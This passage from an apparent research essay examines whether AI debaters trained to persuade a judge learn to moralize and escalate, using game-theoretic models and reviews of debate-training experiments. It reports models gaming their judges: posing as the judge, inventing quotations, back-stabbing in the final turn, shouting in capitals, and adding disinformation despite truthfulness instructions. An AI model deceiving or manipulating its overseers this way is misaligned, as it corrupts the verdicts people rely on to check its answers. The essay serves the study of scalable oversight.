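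The experiment also did not test whether an opponent can counter the manipulation by pointing it out. Liu and colleagues kept the other side's speeches the same as in the plain debate, so the opponent never mentioned the manipulation. A real opponent could have quoted the offending passage and explained what was wrong with it, and more than 30% of judges might then have noticed.

By a rough calculation, an opponent's accusation could remove about half of the manipulative side's advantage. Judges chose that side 59% of the time overall. If an accusation doubled the recognition rate to 60%, and the newly alerted judges behaved like the original 88, that side would win 54% of verdicts. This calculation is generous to exposure because it assumes that recognition caused the whole difference between the two groups.

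### Telling people about the trick

Liu and colleagues did not warn judges about the styles before they voted, but judges who said they were already familiar with the style in their debate chose the manipulative side just as often as those who were not. The researchers also cite earlier work suggesting that generic warnings and labels on AI-generated content are not enough to help people separate persuasive presentation from sound reasoning.

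An accusation from an opponent is more specific than a generic warning. The closest experiments study coded racial appeals in American elections, in which a candidate attacks an opponent using subtle references that play on racial attitudes. Irving and Askell mention that an AI system might learn to use coded racial language because it makes policy arguments more convincing.

One theory predicts that exposure should work well against these appeals, because white voters who want to respect the norm of racial equality will restrain their racial resentment once somebody calls an appeal racist. *Countering Implicit Appeals* (Tokeshi and Mendelberg, 2015) tested this kind of response in two survey experiments and found mixed evidence that calling an appeal "racial" neutralized the damage to the attacked candidate. A credible justification from the candidate for the criticized behaviour worked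 more consistently. More recent tests have failed to support the theory, according to the conference abstract *The "Racist Card"* (2026), which argues that accusations of racism are losing their political power.

Racial appeals are only loosely comparable to moralizing. A voter may be ashamed to discover that an appeal has exploited her prejudices, but a judge moved by concern for stranded nurses has no reason to be ashamed and may even be proud of her concern. Exposure could therefore be less effective against moralizing than against racial appeals. If Tokeshi and Mendelberg's finding about justifications carries over, the debater for the vans should explain how the nurses would get home, whether or not it also accuses the other side of moralizing.

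Demos' *Exposing racism works better than silence* reports a more encouraging result. Activists visited 800 homes in Minnesota to test two rebuttals of a candidate's coded racial appeals. The rebuttal that drew attention to race worked better than the one that avoided the subject. Demos is an advocacy group whose own researchers helped design the experiment, so its account is weak evidence. The successful rebuttal also gave listeners a villain by accusing the candidate of dividing people to gain power for himself and kickbacks for his donors, so its success could support escalation as much as exposure.

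### Getting back to the evidence

A judge can recognize a moralizing speech as manipulative and still reach the wrong verdict. In the detective-story experiment, judges who recognized the manipulative side were right about as often (52.3%) as those who did not (51.2%).

The design partly explains this. Half the manipulative speeches accused the true culprit, so a judge who discounted them would move away from the truth about as often as towards it. Discounting moralizing would make verdicts more accurate if only dishonest debaters moralized, but the debater for the vans could moralize too, by calling the empty bus cruel. A judge who penalized this might vote to keep the bus, although the evidence favours the vans.

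Liu and colleagues also analysed 242 written explanations for signs of what judges had paid attention to. Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence had identified the culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. The benefit depended heavily on the story, which weakens the case for directing judges to the evidence. In the necklace story, where heel marks were an important clue, judges who relied on physical evidence were right 85% of the time, compared with 25% for the others. In the story about the missing student, they did slightly worse than the others.

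Concentrating on physical evidence did not protect judges from manipulation either. In the manipulated debates, judges who did this chose the manipulative side 69% of the time. In the necklace story, one judge weighed a colonel's large pockets against some marks in the carpet and found the pockets more persuasive. The side that stressed the pockets was using the verbose style and accusing an innocent man. Its longer speech may have made the weaker clue look stronger.

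An accusation that ends with "look at the evidence" may therefore achieve little. The debater for the vans would do better to name the fact that matters and explain why it matters more than what the other side has stressed. That takes space, and in the bus example, the first 29 of the exposing reply's 56 words describe what the opponent said and failed to ask. With a limit of 100 words a turn, as in Carro and colleagues' experiment, a debater that used more words on the accusation would soon run short of room for waiting times and costs.

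Repeating the accusation may not help. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's opening statement produced essentially all the improvement in the judge's verdicts, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Their judges were AI models ruling on code and puzzles, so human judges of a moralized dispute might still benefit from a second explanation.

### When the accusation is the problem

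One objection to exposure is that accusing an opponent of moralizing can itself be moralizing. The debater for the vans might say, "My opponent is exploiting your sympathy for the poor. No honest judge would reward that." This uses the value of honesty to support a demand to vote against the bus, so it appears to meet Becker and colleagues' definition of moralization. It is also moralizing in the narrower sense, because a judge who still prefers the bus now looks dishonest. The accusation also gives the judge no information about the vans.

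The debater can avoid this by criticizing the speech and supplying the missing fact, as the exposing reply in the bus example does. A judge can accept that criticism and still vote for the bus if she doubts the operators' promises. So a debater can expose moralizing without moralizing, but one rewarded for winning will choose whichever version persuades the judge. Liu and colleagues told their models which style to use, so their experiment cannot show which version training would favour.

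A dishonest debater can also dismiss a sound moral argument by calling it moralizing. Suppose the debater for the bus says that the change would be unjust if the vans cannot carry wheelchairs. The debater for the vans has no answer, so it calls this emotional blackmail and tells the judge to stick to the figures. If the judge has learned to distrust moral appeals, she may ignore the most important point in the debate. Both sides in a symmetric debate can make such accusations, so if the judge takes them seriously, a dishonest debater can benefit from them too.

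The honest debater can reply that the argument depends on whether the vans have ramps, and challenge its opponent to show that they do. A sound moral argument usually depends on some fact like this, and pointing to it shows the judge that there is more to the argument than pity. The opponent can hardly answer by repeating the accusation. This resembles the original hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, though it again requires a judge who checks the facts.

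If both sides make accusations equally often, the honest side benefits only to the extent that judges believe true accusations more readily than false ones. In the detective-story experiment, about 55% of judges reported noticing bias in the manipulated debates, but so did 49% of those who read a plain debate. These judges were relying on their own impressions, and a debater that quoted the offending words might help them tell manipulated debates from plain ones. But if almost half of judges see bias in a debate that wasn't deliberately manipulated, they may also believe a false accusation.

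An honest debater could also make a false accusation by mistake. The models in Becker and colleagues' tests often mistook neutral uses of moral words for moralizing. A debater with the same tendency might see the word "unjust" in the argument about wheelchairs, accuse its opponent of moralizing, and never address the question of ramps.

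## Why might both debaters raise the moral stakes?

A debater can answer an opponent's moralizing by exposing it or by moralizing in return. Exposing it uses words that could have gone to moralizing, and the judge may not believe the accusation. A model trained to win will learn whichever reply wins more often. A small game, with numbers invented for illustration, helps show what determines which reply that is.

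### A small game

Take the bus dispute again, with two equally able debaters. The honest debater argues for the vans and the dishonest debater for the bus. Each picks one style for the whole debate. It can stay on the merits and expose any moralizing by the other side (X), or it can moralize (M). The recognition rate, q, is the share of judges who correctly notice which side is moralizing. The honest debater's chance of winning is then:

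| | Dishonest debater plays X | Dishonest debater plays M |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest debater plays X** | 0.70 | 0.55 + 0.25q |
| **Honest debater plays M** | 0.85 − 0.25q | 0.60 |

When both debaters argue only on the merits, the honest one wins 70% of the time. A debater who moralizes alone raises their chance of winning by 15 percentage points if no judge notices the moralizing, and lowers it by 10 if every judge does. When both moralize, the honest debater wins 60% of the time. This figure assumes that two strong moral appeals make the evidence harder to follow.

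The dishonest debater's chance of winning is one minus the honest debater's. If the honest debater stays on the merits, the dishonest debater wins with probability 0.30 by doing the same and 0.45 − 0.25q by moralizing, so it does better by moralizing when q is below 0.6. If the honest debater moralizes, the dishonest debater wins with probability 0.40 by moralizing too and 0.15 + 0.25q by staying on the merits, so it does better by moralizing unless q is 1, when the two options are equal.

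The honest debater has a different calculation. If its opponent stays on the merits, it gains by moralizing when 0.85 − 0.25q is more than 0.70, which again means q below 0.6. If its opponent moralizes, replying in kind wins 0.60 and exposure wins 0.55 + 0.25q, so it should reply in kind only when q is below 0.2. Putting the best replies together gives three regimes:

- Below 0.2, both debaters moralize, and the honest one wins 60% of the time.
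- Between 0.2 and 0.6, only the dishonest debater moralizes. The honest one exposes it and wins between 60% and 70% of the time, depending on q.
- Above 0.6, neither moralizes, and the honest debater wins 70% of the time.

The 30% recognition rate in the detective-story experiment would fall in the middle regime, where the honest debater would win 62.5% of the time. But that experiment had no opponent pointing out the manipulation, and the boundaries between the regimes depend on the payoffs.

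More generally, let s be the advantage of moralizing unnoticed, r the rate at which recognition reduces it, and d the honest debater's loss when both sides moralize. The dishonest debater moralizes when q < s/r, and the honest debater moralizes in reply when q < (s − d)/r. In the example, s is 0.15, r is 0.25 and d is 0.10. If d were zero, both debaters would moralize when q is below 0.6 and neither would when it is above 0.6, so the middle regime would disappear. If d were as large as s, the honest debater would never moralize in reply. Whether an equal opponent escalates therefore depends a good deal on how badly mutual moralizing confuses the judge.

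The recognition rate, q, may also change during training. If a model discovers a kind of moralizing that judges rarely notice, q falls, and the debaters could shift from exposing moralizing to escalating it without any change in the rules. But the model may also get better at exposing moralizing, so it is hard to predict whether q will rise or fall.

### Who loses from escalation

The debaters have no shared interest in restraint, because the game is zero-sum. An ordinary arms race is different because it leaves both countries poorer, which gives both a reason to sign a treaty. If both debaters switch from restraint to moralizing, the honest debater's chance of winning falls from 0.70 to 0.60 and the dishonest debater's rises from 0.30 to 0.40. The dishonest debater would refuse to agree to restraint, since the evidence is against it and it benefits from anything that distracts the judge.

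A model in self-play has nothing to gain from a return to restraint either, since it wins half its debates whatever it does.

Escalation hurts the overseer instead. Out of 1,000 debates, it produces 400 wrong verdicts where restraint would produce 300, and each wrong verdict rewards the model for defending a wrong answer. The judges may also become less willing to compromise, if the effect Kodapanakkal and colleagues found with one-sided messages carries over to debates.

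### Training debaters on mathematics

The closest evidence on what trained debaters learn comes from mathematics. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in a well-known American competition. The model wrote a solution and a final answer as the solver, then argued against the solution as the critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether the final answer was correct.

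The judge voted eight times on each debate. If the solver got six votes, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The judge never changed, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress. The solver and critic were equal in ability, but the critic always read the solution first and then attacked it, so the debate was only partly symmetric.

The researchers compared this with training the solver alone against the same judge. Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, even as the judge's rewards kept rising. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed roughly at that level. Rewarding the model directly for correct answers, without a judge, produced a peak of 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers. The two-point gain is small, and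 the researchers consider the sustained accuracy more important. On tasks where nobody knows the right answers, an overseer could not tell when to stop training to avoid a decline.

The solver without a critic had learned judge hacking. It inserted comments in which it posed as the judge or as a critic. When training was 30% complete, it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's visible responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver that faced a critic did not develop these habits, though it still took mathematical shortcuts. This is good evidence that an opponent can suppress a manipulative habit that develops without one. But posing as the judge is a fairly obvious trick, and a critic may find moralizing harder to discredit.

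#### Word limits

The critic also exploited the judge. In preliminary runs with no length limit, its critiques grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer text. The team's blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reports that the solver's accuracy collapsed in these runs.

The researchers then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. All three limits prevented the collapse. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, using bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated, but the solver's accuracy remained stable. The researchers believe that debate training will usually lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. They acknowledge that a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle error.

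A word limit does less to prevent moralizing. The line about decent people not haggling is only 15 words long, so it would fit in even the shortest critique, and exposing it takes more words.

#### What the reward taught

Instructions had little lasting effect on the critic. The researchers tried two prompts, one describing it as an "Honest Broker" that should confirm correct solutions and the other asking for the strongest evidence against the solution. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, and it was equally adversarial with either prompt. In other runs, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, but training overrode that instruction because correct answers won more often. If moralizing wins debates, telling a debater not to moralize will probably fail too.

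Manipulation may also spread because it transfers easily. After the model trained on a fifth of the problems, its ability to please the judge carried over to new problems better than its ability to solve them. The researchers suggest that this is because a judge makes similar mistakes on every problem, while each problem requires its own mathematics. Moralizing seems to have the same advantage. A line about decent people not haggling would also work in a dispute about a library or a hospital, but the fifteen-minute wait is only useful in an argument about these vans.

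Honest persuasion was slower to learn. In a further experiment, the researchers used the correct answers to train the critic alone. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well when rewarded for that, but it made slow progress when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, possibly because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent. Exposing moralizing also requires changing a judge's mind, so debaters might learn to moralize long before they learn to expose it effectively. The small game leaves out this possible delay because both styles are equally available from the start.

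### When the solver could answer back

The researchers also tested a weaker judge. They turned off its private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably could not solve the problems itself. The critic took advantage by bluffing, which easily swayed the judge. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and put its claims in bold and capitals.

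The researchers then let the solver reply to the critique. The solver escalated, using bold text, capitals and accusatory language toward the critic. Yet the judge now seemed to focus on the mathematics, and its verdicts matched the correct answers better than without the rebuttal. The solver's accuracy almost reached the level it had achieved with a critic and the stronger judge. The judge still became less reliable as training went on, and a rebuttal had not helped in preliminary runs with the stronger judge.

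This is probably the closest published research has come to showing that trained debaters answer each other in kind, and the outcome was fairly good. But the experiment compared an angry rebuttal with no rebuttal. The solver presumably defended its mathematics as well as attacking the critic, so a calm defence might have worked at least as well. The judge could also check an invented quotation against the solution, while a charge of cruelty is much harder to check.

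The DeepMind team can tolerate a lot of bad rhetoric because it keeps only the solver's first answer once training is over. In its blog post, the team compares the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney and accepts that the critic may lie if this helps the solver learn correct answers. The team admits that the critic fell short even of this ideal when it wrote in capitals and referred to a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". The team wants to reduce such behaviour.

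If the council saw only the trained model's first answer about the bus, the same defence would apply. Moralizing in the later turns could even help by making that answer more robust. But a model may learn to moralize in its first answer to protect it from attack, and councillors who read the full debate would still see all the accusations.

### A critic that kept exploiting the judge

A smaller experiment had a less encouraging result. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (2026), Wells, Velja and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B to propose and criticize solutions to mathematics problems. The main judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. In the longer version of the debate, the proposer could answer the first critique, but the critic spoke last.

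After about 50 training steps, the judge became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, repeatedly calling it inadequate. It had also learned to say in its first critique that the solution appeared correct, then denounce it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues call this the "back-stab". The same pattern emerged more slowly when they used a copy of Qwen3-30B as the judge.

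The proposer's accuracy still kept improving. With the weaker judge, it improved more than when the proposer faced the judge alone. Even if the critic usually wins, a better solution may win slightly more often than a worse one, and the proposer can learn from that difference. Wells and colleagues point out that an overseer who only wants good solutions might accept a critic that usually wins, but one who relies on the verdicts could not.

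They blame two features of the setup: the critic has the last word, and it is rewarded only when the judge rejects a solution, which gives it no incentive to be honest. The second problem gets worse as the solver improves. In the DeepMind study, the solver was right about three quarters of the time, so roughly three in four critiques would have attacked a correct answer. Like the dishonest debater in the small game, a critic in that position has few good arguments and plenty of reason to try other tactics. If an AI debate always assigned one debater to attack the council's proposals, and most of those proposals were sound, that debater would be under similar pressure to moralize.

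It is hard to say why the DeepMind judge held up better. DeepMind's researchers limited the length of critiques and used stronger models on harder problems. They note that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the problems in Wells and colleagues' experiment, and think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning. Wells and colleagues report one training run of each type and call their results preliminary. Both experiments, however, produced an emphatic critic. Its language was about inadequate proofs, not wickedness, but as in moralizing, condemnation could take the place of an identifiable fault.

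#### Does the opponent need to compete?

An overseer might avoid escalation by using an opponent that has not been trained to win. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) offers some support for this. Arcadia Alignment used ready-made models to generate many solutions and critiques for 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proof. It then selected the ones most likely to win, as a less resource-intensive substitute for training.

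Adding an ordinary critic reduced judge hacking in programming and formal proofs. Selecting the critiques that most reduced the solver's chances made almost no further difference to solution accuracy in programming, formal proofs or puzzles. Adding a rebuttal improved results in programming and puzzles but worsened them in formal proofs.

If trained models behaved the same way, an overseer could get most of the benefit of debate from an opponent with little incentive to escalate. But the DeepMind researchers found in preliminary experiments that ready-made critics worked no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic had to train alongside the solver. Arcadia Alignment also acknowledges that its method could miss tricks that work across many questions, and moralizing might be one of them.

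Competition between trained debaters sometimes makes judges more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, where they trained debaters on reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers. Each debater had to defend a wrong answer half the time, as in the small game, and neither was permanently assigned to find fault. The debaters were older models, and the questions had answers in a text.

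### Competing for voters

None of these experiments involved politics, where moralizing is common. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over simulated voters. A model wrote two campaign statements based on a real congressional candidate's biography. GPT-4o mini then played 20 voters with different personas, who chose between the statements. They trained the model to produce more statements like the one most voters preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the voters' comments.

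The trained models won more votes and blamed more opponents. In one example, the untrained model described its candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution" without naming anyone who threatened it. The trained model described the candidate as standing against "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The second description is moralizing in the narrower sense, because it makes a reader who disagrees with the candidate appear to be taking part in the assault.

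The average changes were modest. In the better-performing version, Llama won 54.9% of the vote against its untrained self, and the share of its statements that GPT-4o classed as populist rose from 23.0% to 25.0%. With the simpler method, Qwen won 52.4%, and its share of populist statements rose from 26.7% to 30.0%. The summary of *Moloch's Bargain* reports a 4.9% gain in votes alongside a 12.5% increase in populist rhetoric, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen. Disinformation in campaign statements also rose for both models, although they were instructed to remain truthful.

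El and Zou also trained the models to write sales pitches and social media posts. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts. People preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches 56.2% of the time, but El and Zou did not test the campaign statements on people.

The election experiment suggests that competition for an audience can reward a speaker for casting someone as a villain. It does not show what happens in a debate, because the models could not respond to each other's statements. In terms of the small game, they could moralize but not expose moralizing. In a debate, an opponent might have asked what the "assault on our Constitution" was, and the phrase might then have won fewer votes.

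### Moral outbidding among people

*Moral Grandstanding* (Tosi and Warmke, 2016) describes how people can escalate even when they agree. Tosi and Warmke describe grandstanding as moral talk that aims to convince others that the speaker is morally respectable. One form is "ramping up", in which people make increasingly strong moral claims. In their example, Ann says that a senator deserves public censure for his behaviour. Biff replies that anyone who really cared about justice would seek the senator's removal from office. Cal mentions his long fight for social justice and suggests criminal charges.

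Tosi and Warmke explain this through social comparison. People like to see themselves, and to be seen, as more moral than most. Biff may have thought that censure was enough, but once Ann has proposed it, he needs a stronger proposal to keep his moral standing. The result is a "moral arms race". Praise can escalate in the same way, when one person calls an act brave and the next calls it the most courageous they have ever seen.

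An AI debater can escalate its moral claims, as Biff does, without being vain. If a judge favours the side that seems to care more, each debater has a reason to seem more concerned than the other. When the debater for the bus mentions stranded nurses, the debater for the vans may need to mention abandoned disabled residents to avoid looking callous. The bus debater might then warn that someone will be attacked while walking home. Each reply is a reasonable way to try to win, but the judge still doesn't learn how long passengers would wait for a van.

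The comparison is imperfect because Ann, Biff and Cal all condemn the senator, so their discussion moves towards one extreme. Debaters on opposite sides can both make stronger claims without moving the judge either way. Tosi and Warmke also rely on philosophical argument and general findings from social psychology, not measurements of how often people ramp up. A reviewer of their later book, *Grandstanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews was sympathetic but not yet convinced that grandstanding is a significant cause of the hostility they want to explain.

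If both debaters keep raising the moral stakes, their audience may eventually tire of it. According to *Moral Grandstanding* (2017), on the American Philosophical Association's Blog of the APA, people who hear too much grandstanding grow cynical about moral claims in general. That cynicism would make moralizing less effective, but it would also make sound moral arguments less persuasive. An AI judge like DeepMind's might never become cynical, because it did not change during training and so could not become less responsive to moral claims as it heard more of them.

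#### Nuclear war and school debates

American school debating provides an anecdotal example of competitors inflating the stakes. According to an article in the Jesuit magazine America, competitors in policy debate, where teams argue over a proposed government policy, began to favour apocalyptic predictions with little regard for their probability. One example was the claim that a new retirement programme would trigger a nuclear war. Teams conceded any argument they failed to answer, however absurd, so debaters learned to speak extremely fast and make as many arguments as possible.

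In *Revisiting Nuclear War*, written for the debate-coaching organization Ethos Debate, an experienced judge found similar arguments against education reform. Most teams answered that nuclear war was unlikely, which the judge considered insufficient. The judge disliked the inflated claims but still advised students to answer some of them in kind, either by arguing that the reform would make the disaster less likely (a "turn") or by outweighing them with similar arguments.

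Both debaters might raise the moral stakes partly because a judge who multiplies harm by probability gives them an incentive to exaggerate the harm. It is easier to name a larger disaster than to prove that a disaster is almost impossible. For example, if a policy had a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people, its expected toll would be 8,000 deaths, which would far outweigh any effect of a school reform. An opponent who persuaded the judge that the probability was only one in ten million would still face an expected toll of 800 deaths.

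A claim about nuclear war is a factual prediction and need not be moralizing, but it can have a similar effect because, like moralizing, it makes ordinary drawbacks look too trivial to mention. Coaches and customs may also encourage school debaters to make such arguments, so their habits may be poor evidence of what an AI system would learn from a judge who dismissed far-fetched harms.

### Debates that calmed down

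The main evidence against escalation comes from Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*. They chose 131 relationship disputes that had divided human readers, all from a Reddit forum where people ask who is in the wrong. They gave AI agents personas that differed in traits such as age, politics and personality, then paired agents that disagreed about who was to blame. Each pair argued for up to five rounds. After every turn, the agent that had just spoken rated the two parties' blame on a five-point scale.

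Another language model rated each turn for appeals to emotion, to authority or credibility, and to logic. Appeals to emotion and credibility declined as the debates went on, even as the agents grew more confident. The overall pattern held for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, but Qwen3-235B differed notably. So at least some models can argue repeatedly about blame without increasing their appeals to emotion, even on subjects that invite moralizing.

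These agents had much less reason to escalate than debaters in AI debate. They had no judge to persuade and no reward for winning, and each could come to agree with its opponent and explain why. Liu, Song and colleagues prompted ready-made models instead of training them, so the agents had no chance to learn that a harsher style worked better. The critic in the DeepMind study was also often willing to concede at the start of training.

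Moralizing can be quite calm, so a fall in emotional appeals does not necessarily mean a fall in moralizing. The debates also ended as soon as the agents agreed, so the later turns came only from pairs that were still arguing and are hard to compare with the opening turns.

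## If both sides moralize, do their appeals cancel out?

Suppose both debaters moralize, one calling it cruel to scrap the evening bus and the other calling it cruel to keep it. Even if the two appeals are equally strong, they may not cancel out. Most judges may still choose the better side, but the majority can be smaller than if they had decided on the ridership records alone, which makes the verdict less reliable. The appeals can also turn everyone against the six-month trial.

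### A model of the judge

A simple model keeps these effects apart. It gives the log-odds that the judge votes for the honest debater:

log-odds = wE + m(A_h − A_d)

E is the strength of the evidence for the honest debater's answer, and w is the weight the judge gives it. A_h and A_d are the strengths of the honest and dishonest debaters' moral appeals, and m is how much these appeals sway the judge. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so zero means an even chance.

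In the small game about escalation, the honest debater won 70% of the time when both sides argued on the merits. That is a log-odds of 0.85, so we can set w to 1 and E to 0.85. If both debaters moralize equally hard, the second term disappears. The honest debater still wins 70% of the time if w stays at 1, but if the moralizing halves w, the log-odds fall to 0.42 and the honest debater wins only about 60% of the time.

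This still counts as cancellation because the verdict tends to favor the side that the evidence supports, but the signal is much weaker. An overseer would need more than four times as many debates to distinguish a 60% win rate from chance as to distinguish a 70% win rate.

The fall in w is an assumption that needs evidence, because it doesn't follow from the equation. Halving is just the amount needed to reproduce the game's figure for mutual moralizing.

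Equal appeals can also lower accuracy when w does not change, because judges differ in what moves them. Suppose half the judges are moved more by the appeal about the stranded nurses and half by the one about the abandoned disabled residents, so that the moral term is −1 for the first group and +1 for the second. The term averages zero across all the judges but is not zero for any of them. The debater for the vans now wins 46% of the first group and 86% of the second, or 66% overall. If both debaters double the intensity of their appeals, the figures become 24% and 95%, and the overall rate drops to 59%.

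### Experiments with competing frames

Political scientists have tested a similar question with frames, which are ways of presenting an issue that stress some considerations over others. Many early experiments gave each participant a single frame and found that opinions moved towards it. Sniderman and Theriault (2004) objected in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* that in real politics people usually hear the other side's frame too.

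The experiments used issues that were important, longstanding and openly contested. One was government spending on the poor. Some survey respondents heard this spending framed as giving poor people the chance to get ahead, some heard it framed as raising taxes on hard-working people, and some heard both frames. Another experiment asked whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a rally, with free speech on one side and public safety on the other.

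When respondents heard only one frame, the two frames moved opinions in opposite directions. When respondents heard both, their average opinion was close to that of people who had heard neither, so the frames canceled out in the ordinary sense. But the respondents' opinions also matched their broader political outlook more closely. Sniderman and Theriault concluded that competing frames help people choose "the side of the issue that fits their deeper-lying political principles".

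That result is encouraging for voters. Whether the state should do more for the poor is partly a question of principle, and a liberal and a conservative who answer it differently may both be voting responsibly. The result is less encouraging for AI debate. If a judge hears two moral appeals about the bus and falls back on her general view of public services, neither debater has swayed her, but she still doesn't know how long passengers would wait for a van. Her verdict may depend on her politics, as in the example where equal appeals split the judges into two groups. Sniderman and Theriault's questions had no correct answer, so their experiments cannot show whether competition made anyone more accurate.

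Chong and Druckman (2007) showed in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* that whether opposing appeals cancel out also depends on which frames compete. They first had people rate possible arguments, then used strong and weak ones in experiments on a hate-group rally and a plan to limit urban growth. In the growth experiment, the strong argument for limits was that they would protect open space, and the strong argument against was their economic costs. The weak arguments were that limits would build a sense of community and that voters weren't competent to decide such matters.

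Two strong frames on opposite sides largely offset each other. When a strong frame competed with a weak one, the strong one still prevailed, and repeating the weak one did little to help it. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people encountered it.

A debater cannot count on offsetting a powerful moral appeal by moralizing just as often, because equal numbers of turns or indignant sentences do not make A_h equal to A_d. In the experiments, however, a weak appeal gained little from repetition, so a debater cannot win simply by saying "cruel" in every speech.

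The frames in both studies were closer to moral argument than to moralizing. They mostly gave people reasons, and a respondent could accept the case for public safety without thinking that defenders of free speech were wicked. No published experiment appears to have shown judges in AI debate two opposed moralizing speeches and compared their verdicts with those from a debate without moralizing.

### Does the evidence lose weight?

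One reason to expect w to fall is that two moralizing debaters, though they disagree about the answer, both tell the judge that the choice between the bus and the vans will show who is decent. The political scientist William Riker used the word "heresthetic" for the art of winning by changing the dimension on which people compare the options, without necessarily persuading them of anything. If only one debater does this, the other can bring the judge back to waiting times and costs, but if both do it, nobody argues for comparing the options that way.

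In Canada's 1988 election, two opposing campaigns made an issue count for more with voters. Conservative leader Brian Mulroney supported a free trade agreement, and Liberal leader John Turner attacked it. *Capturing Campaign Effects* (Brady, Johnston and Sides, 2006) describes how free trade became voters' most important issue as the election approached, and how their positions on it became better predictors of their vote. The quarrel over Quebec's constitutional status faded. The two leaders' arguments may have offset each other on whether free trade was good, but together they raised its importance. However, free trade was a reasonable issue to vote on, and a campaign is not a controlled experiment.

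A closer test comes from Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013), in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*. They gave Americans arguments of varying strength for and against oil drilling and an immigration bill. They also told some participants where the two parties stood, describing the parties as either moderately divided or far apart. Participants who were told the parties were far apart relied more on their own party's endorsement and less on the substance of the arguments, and they were more confident in the resulting opinions.

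In the model, this is a fall in w. It shows that a sense of bitter conflict can reduce the weight people give to good arguments even when both sides are heard. The added confidence is also worrying, because an overseer might otherwise use judges' confidence to find doubtful verdicts. But the participants had parties to follow, and a judge in AI debate may feel no loyalty to either debater. If so, moralizing would have to create the opposing groups as well as the conflict, perhaps by dividing the audience into people who care about nurses and people who do not.

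The best evidence on the other side comes from AI debate. Carro and colleagues cite *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), in which the debaters could see a source text that the judges could not. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. So when both sides become better at influencing the judges, w need not fall and might rise.

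How the debaters persuade presumably matters. Those debates were about reading-comprehension questions, and the debaters could support their claims with passages that the system marked as genuine quotations from the text. A debater under pressure to persuade could therefore give the judge better evidence by finding a better quotation, but a debater who turns a dispute about the bus timetable into a moral issue adds nothing the judge can check. The result is evidence against the idea that any contest of persuasion makes judges worse, but it is only weak evidence about debates in which both sides compete through moral indignation.

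To measure w, researchers would have to vary the evidence as well as compare accuracy in plain and moralized debates, since accuracy can also fall because the two appeals move different judges. The operators might promise a wait of fifteen minutes in one version and forty in another. If the longer wait loses the vans many votes in plain debates but few in moralized ones, the judges have given the evidence less weight in the moralized debates.

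### Equal turns, unequal material

The appeals cancel in the equation only if the two answers offer equally good material for moralizing, and in the bus dispute they probably don't. The debater for the bus can describe a nurse alone at a stop in the rain, a council that put her there and a familiar service about to disappear. The debater for the vans can point to a saving of a third, spread over every household in the town, but its best moral material is the disabled resident who cannot reach the bus stop. If the town had no such residents, the evidence about cost and ridership could be just as strong, but the debater for the vans would have little to moralize about.

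Even when the moral appeals are unequal, the typical verdict is right as long as the dishonest debater's moral advantage, m(A_d − A_h), is smaller than wE. With an advantage of 0.5, the honest debater still wins 59% of the time if the evidence keeps its full weight, but only 48% if mutual moralizing halves w. A lower w therefore makes verdicts less accurate and also lets a smaller moral advantage make the typical verdict wrong.

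The honest debater can also have the better moral material. With the same advantage of 0.5 and the same half-weight for the evidence, the honest debater would win 72% of the time, slightly more than in a plain debate. An overseer who looked only at the win rate would not notice a problem, although the judges would be right for a poor reason. Across many disputes the gains and losses might roughly balance, but the losses would be concentrated where the better answer is dull, such as replacing a pipe before it bursts or closing a half-empty clinic to staff a busy one.

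*Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* compared arguments from harm and fairness with arguments from loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers chose nine issues partly because both sets of values could supply convincing arguments for the stance they planned to defend, such as opposing hate speech or expanding universal healthcare. They argued for only one stance on each issue, so they did not need equally good moral arguments for the opposite one. In a symmetric debate, the two appeals can cancel only if both sides have equally good moral arguments, and an overseer who takes questions as they come cannot select the questions where they do.

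The strength of an appeal also depends on the listener. *Green and Good?* (2024) tested five moral frames in messages about climate change on 715 American adults. A frame that matched a reader's moral values did not make the message seem more effective, but a mismatched frame made it seem less effective. Two speeches that seem equally intense may therefore affect the same judge differently, so matching them by their number of moral words, or by another model's rating of their intensity, would not guarantee that their effects cancel out.

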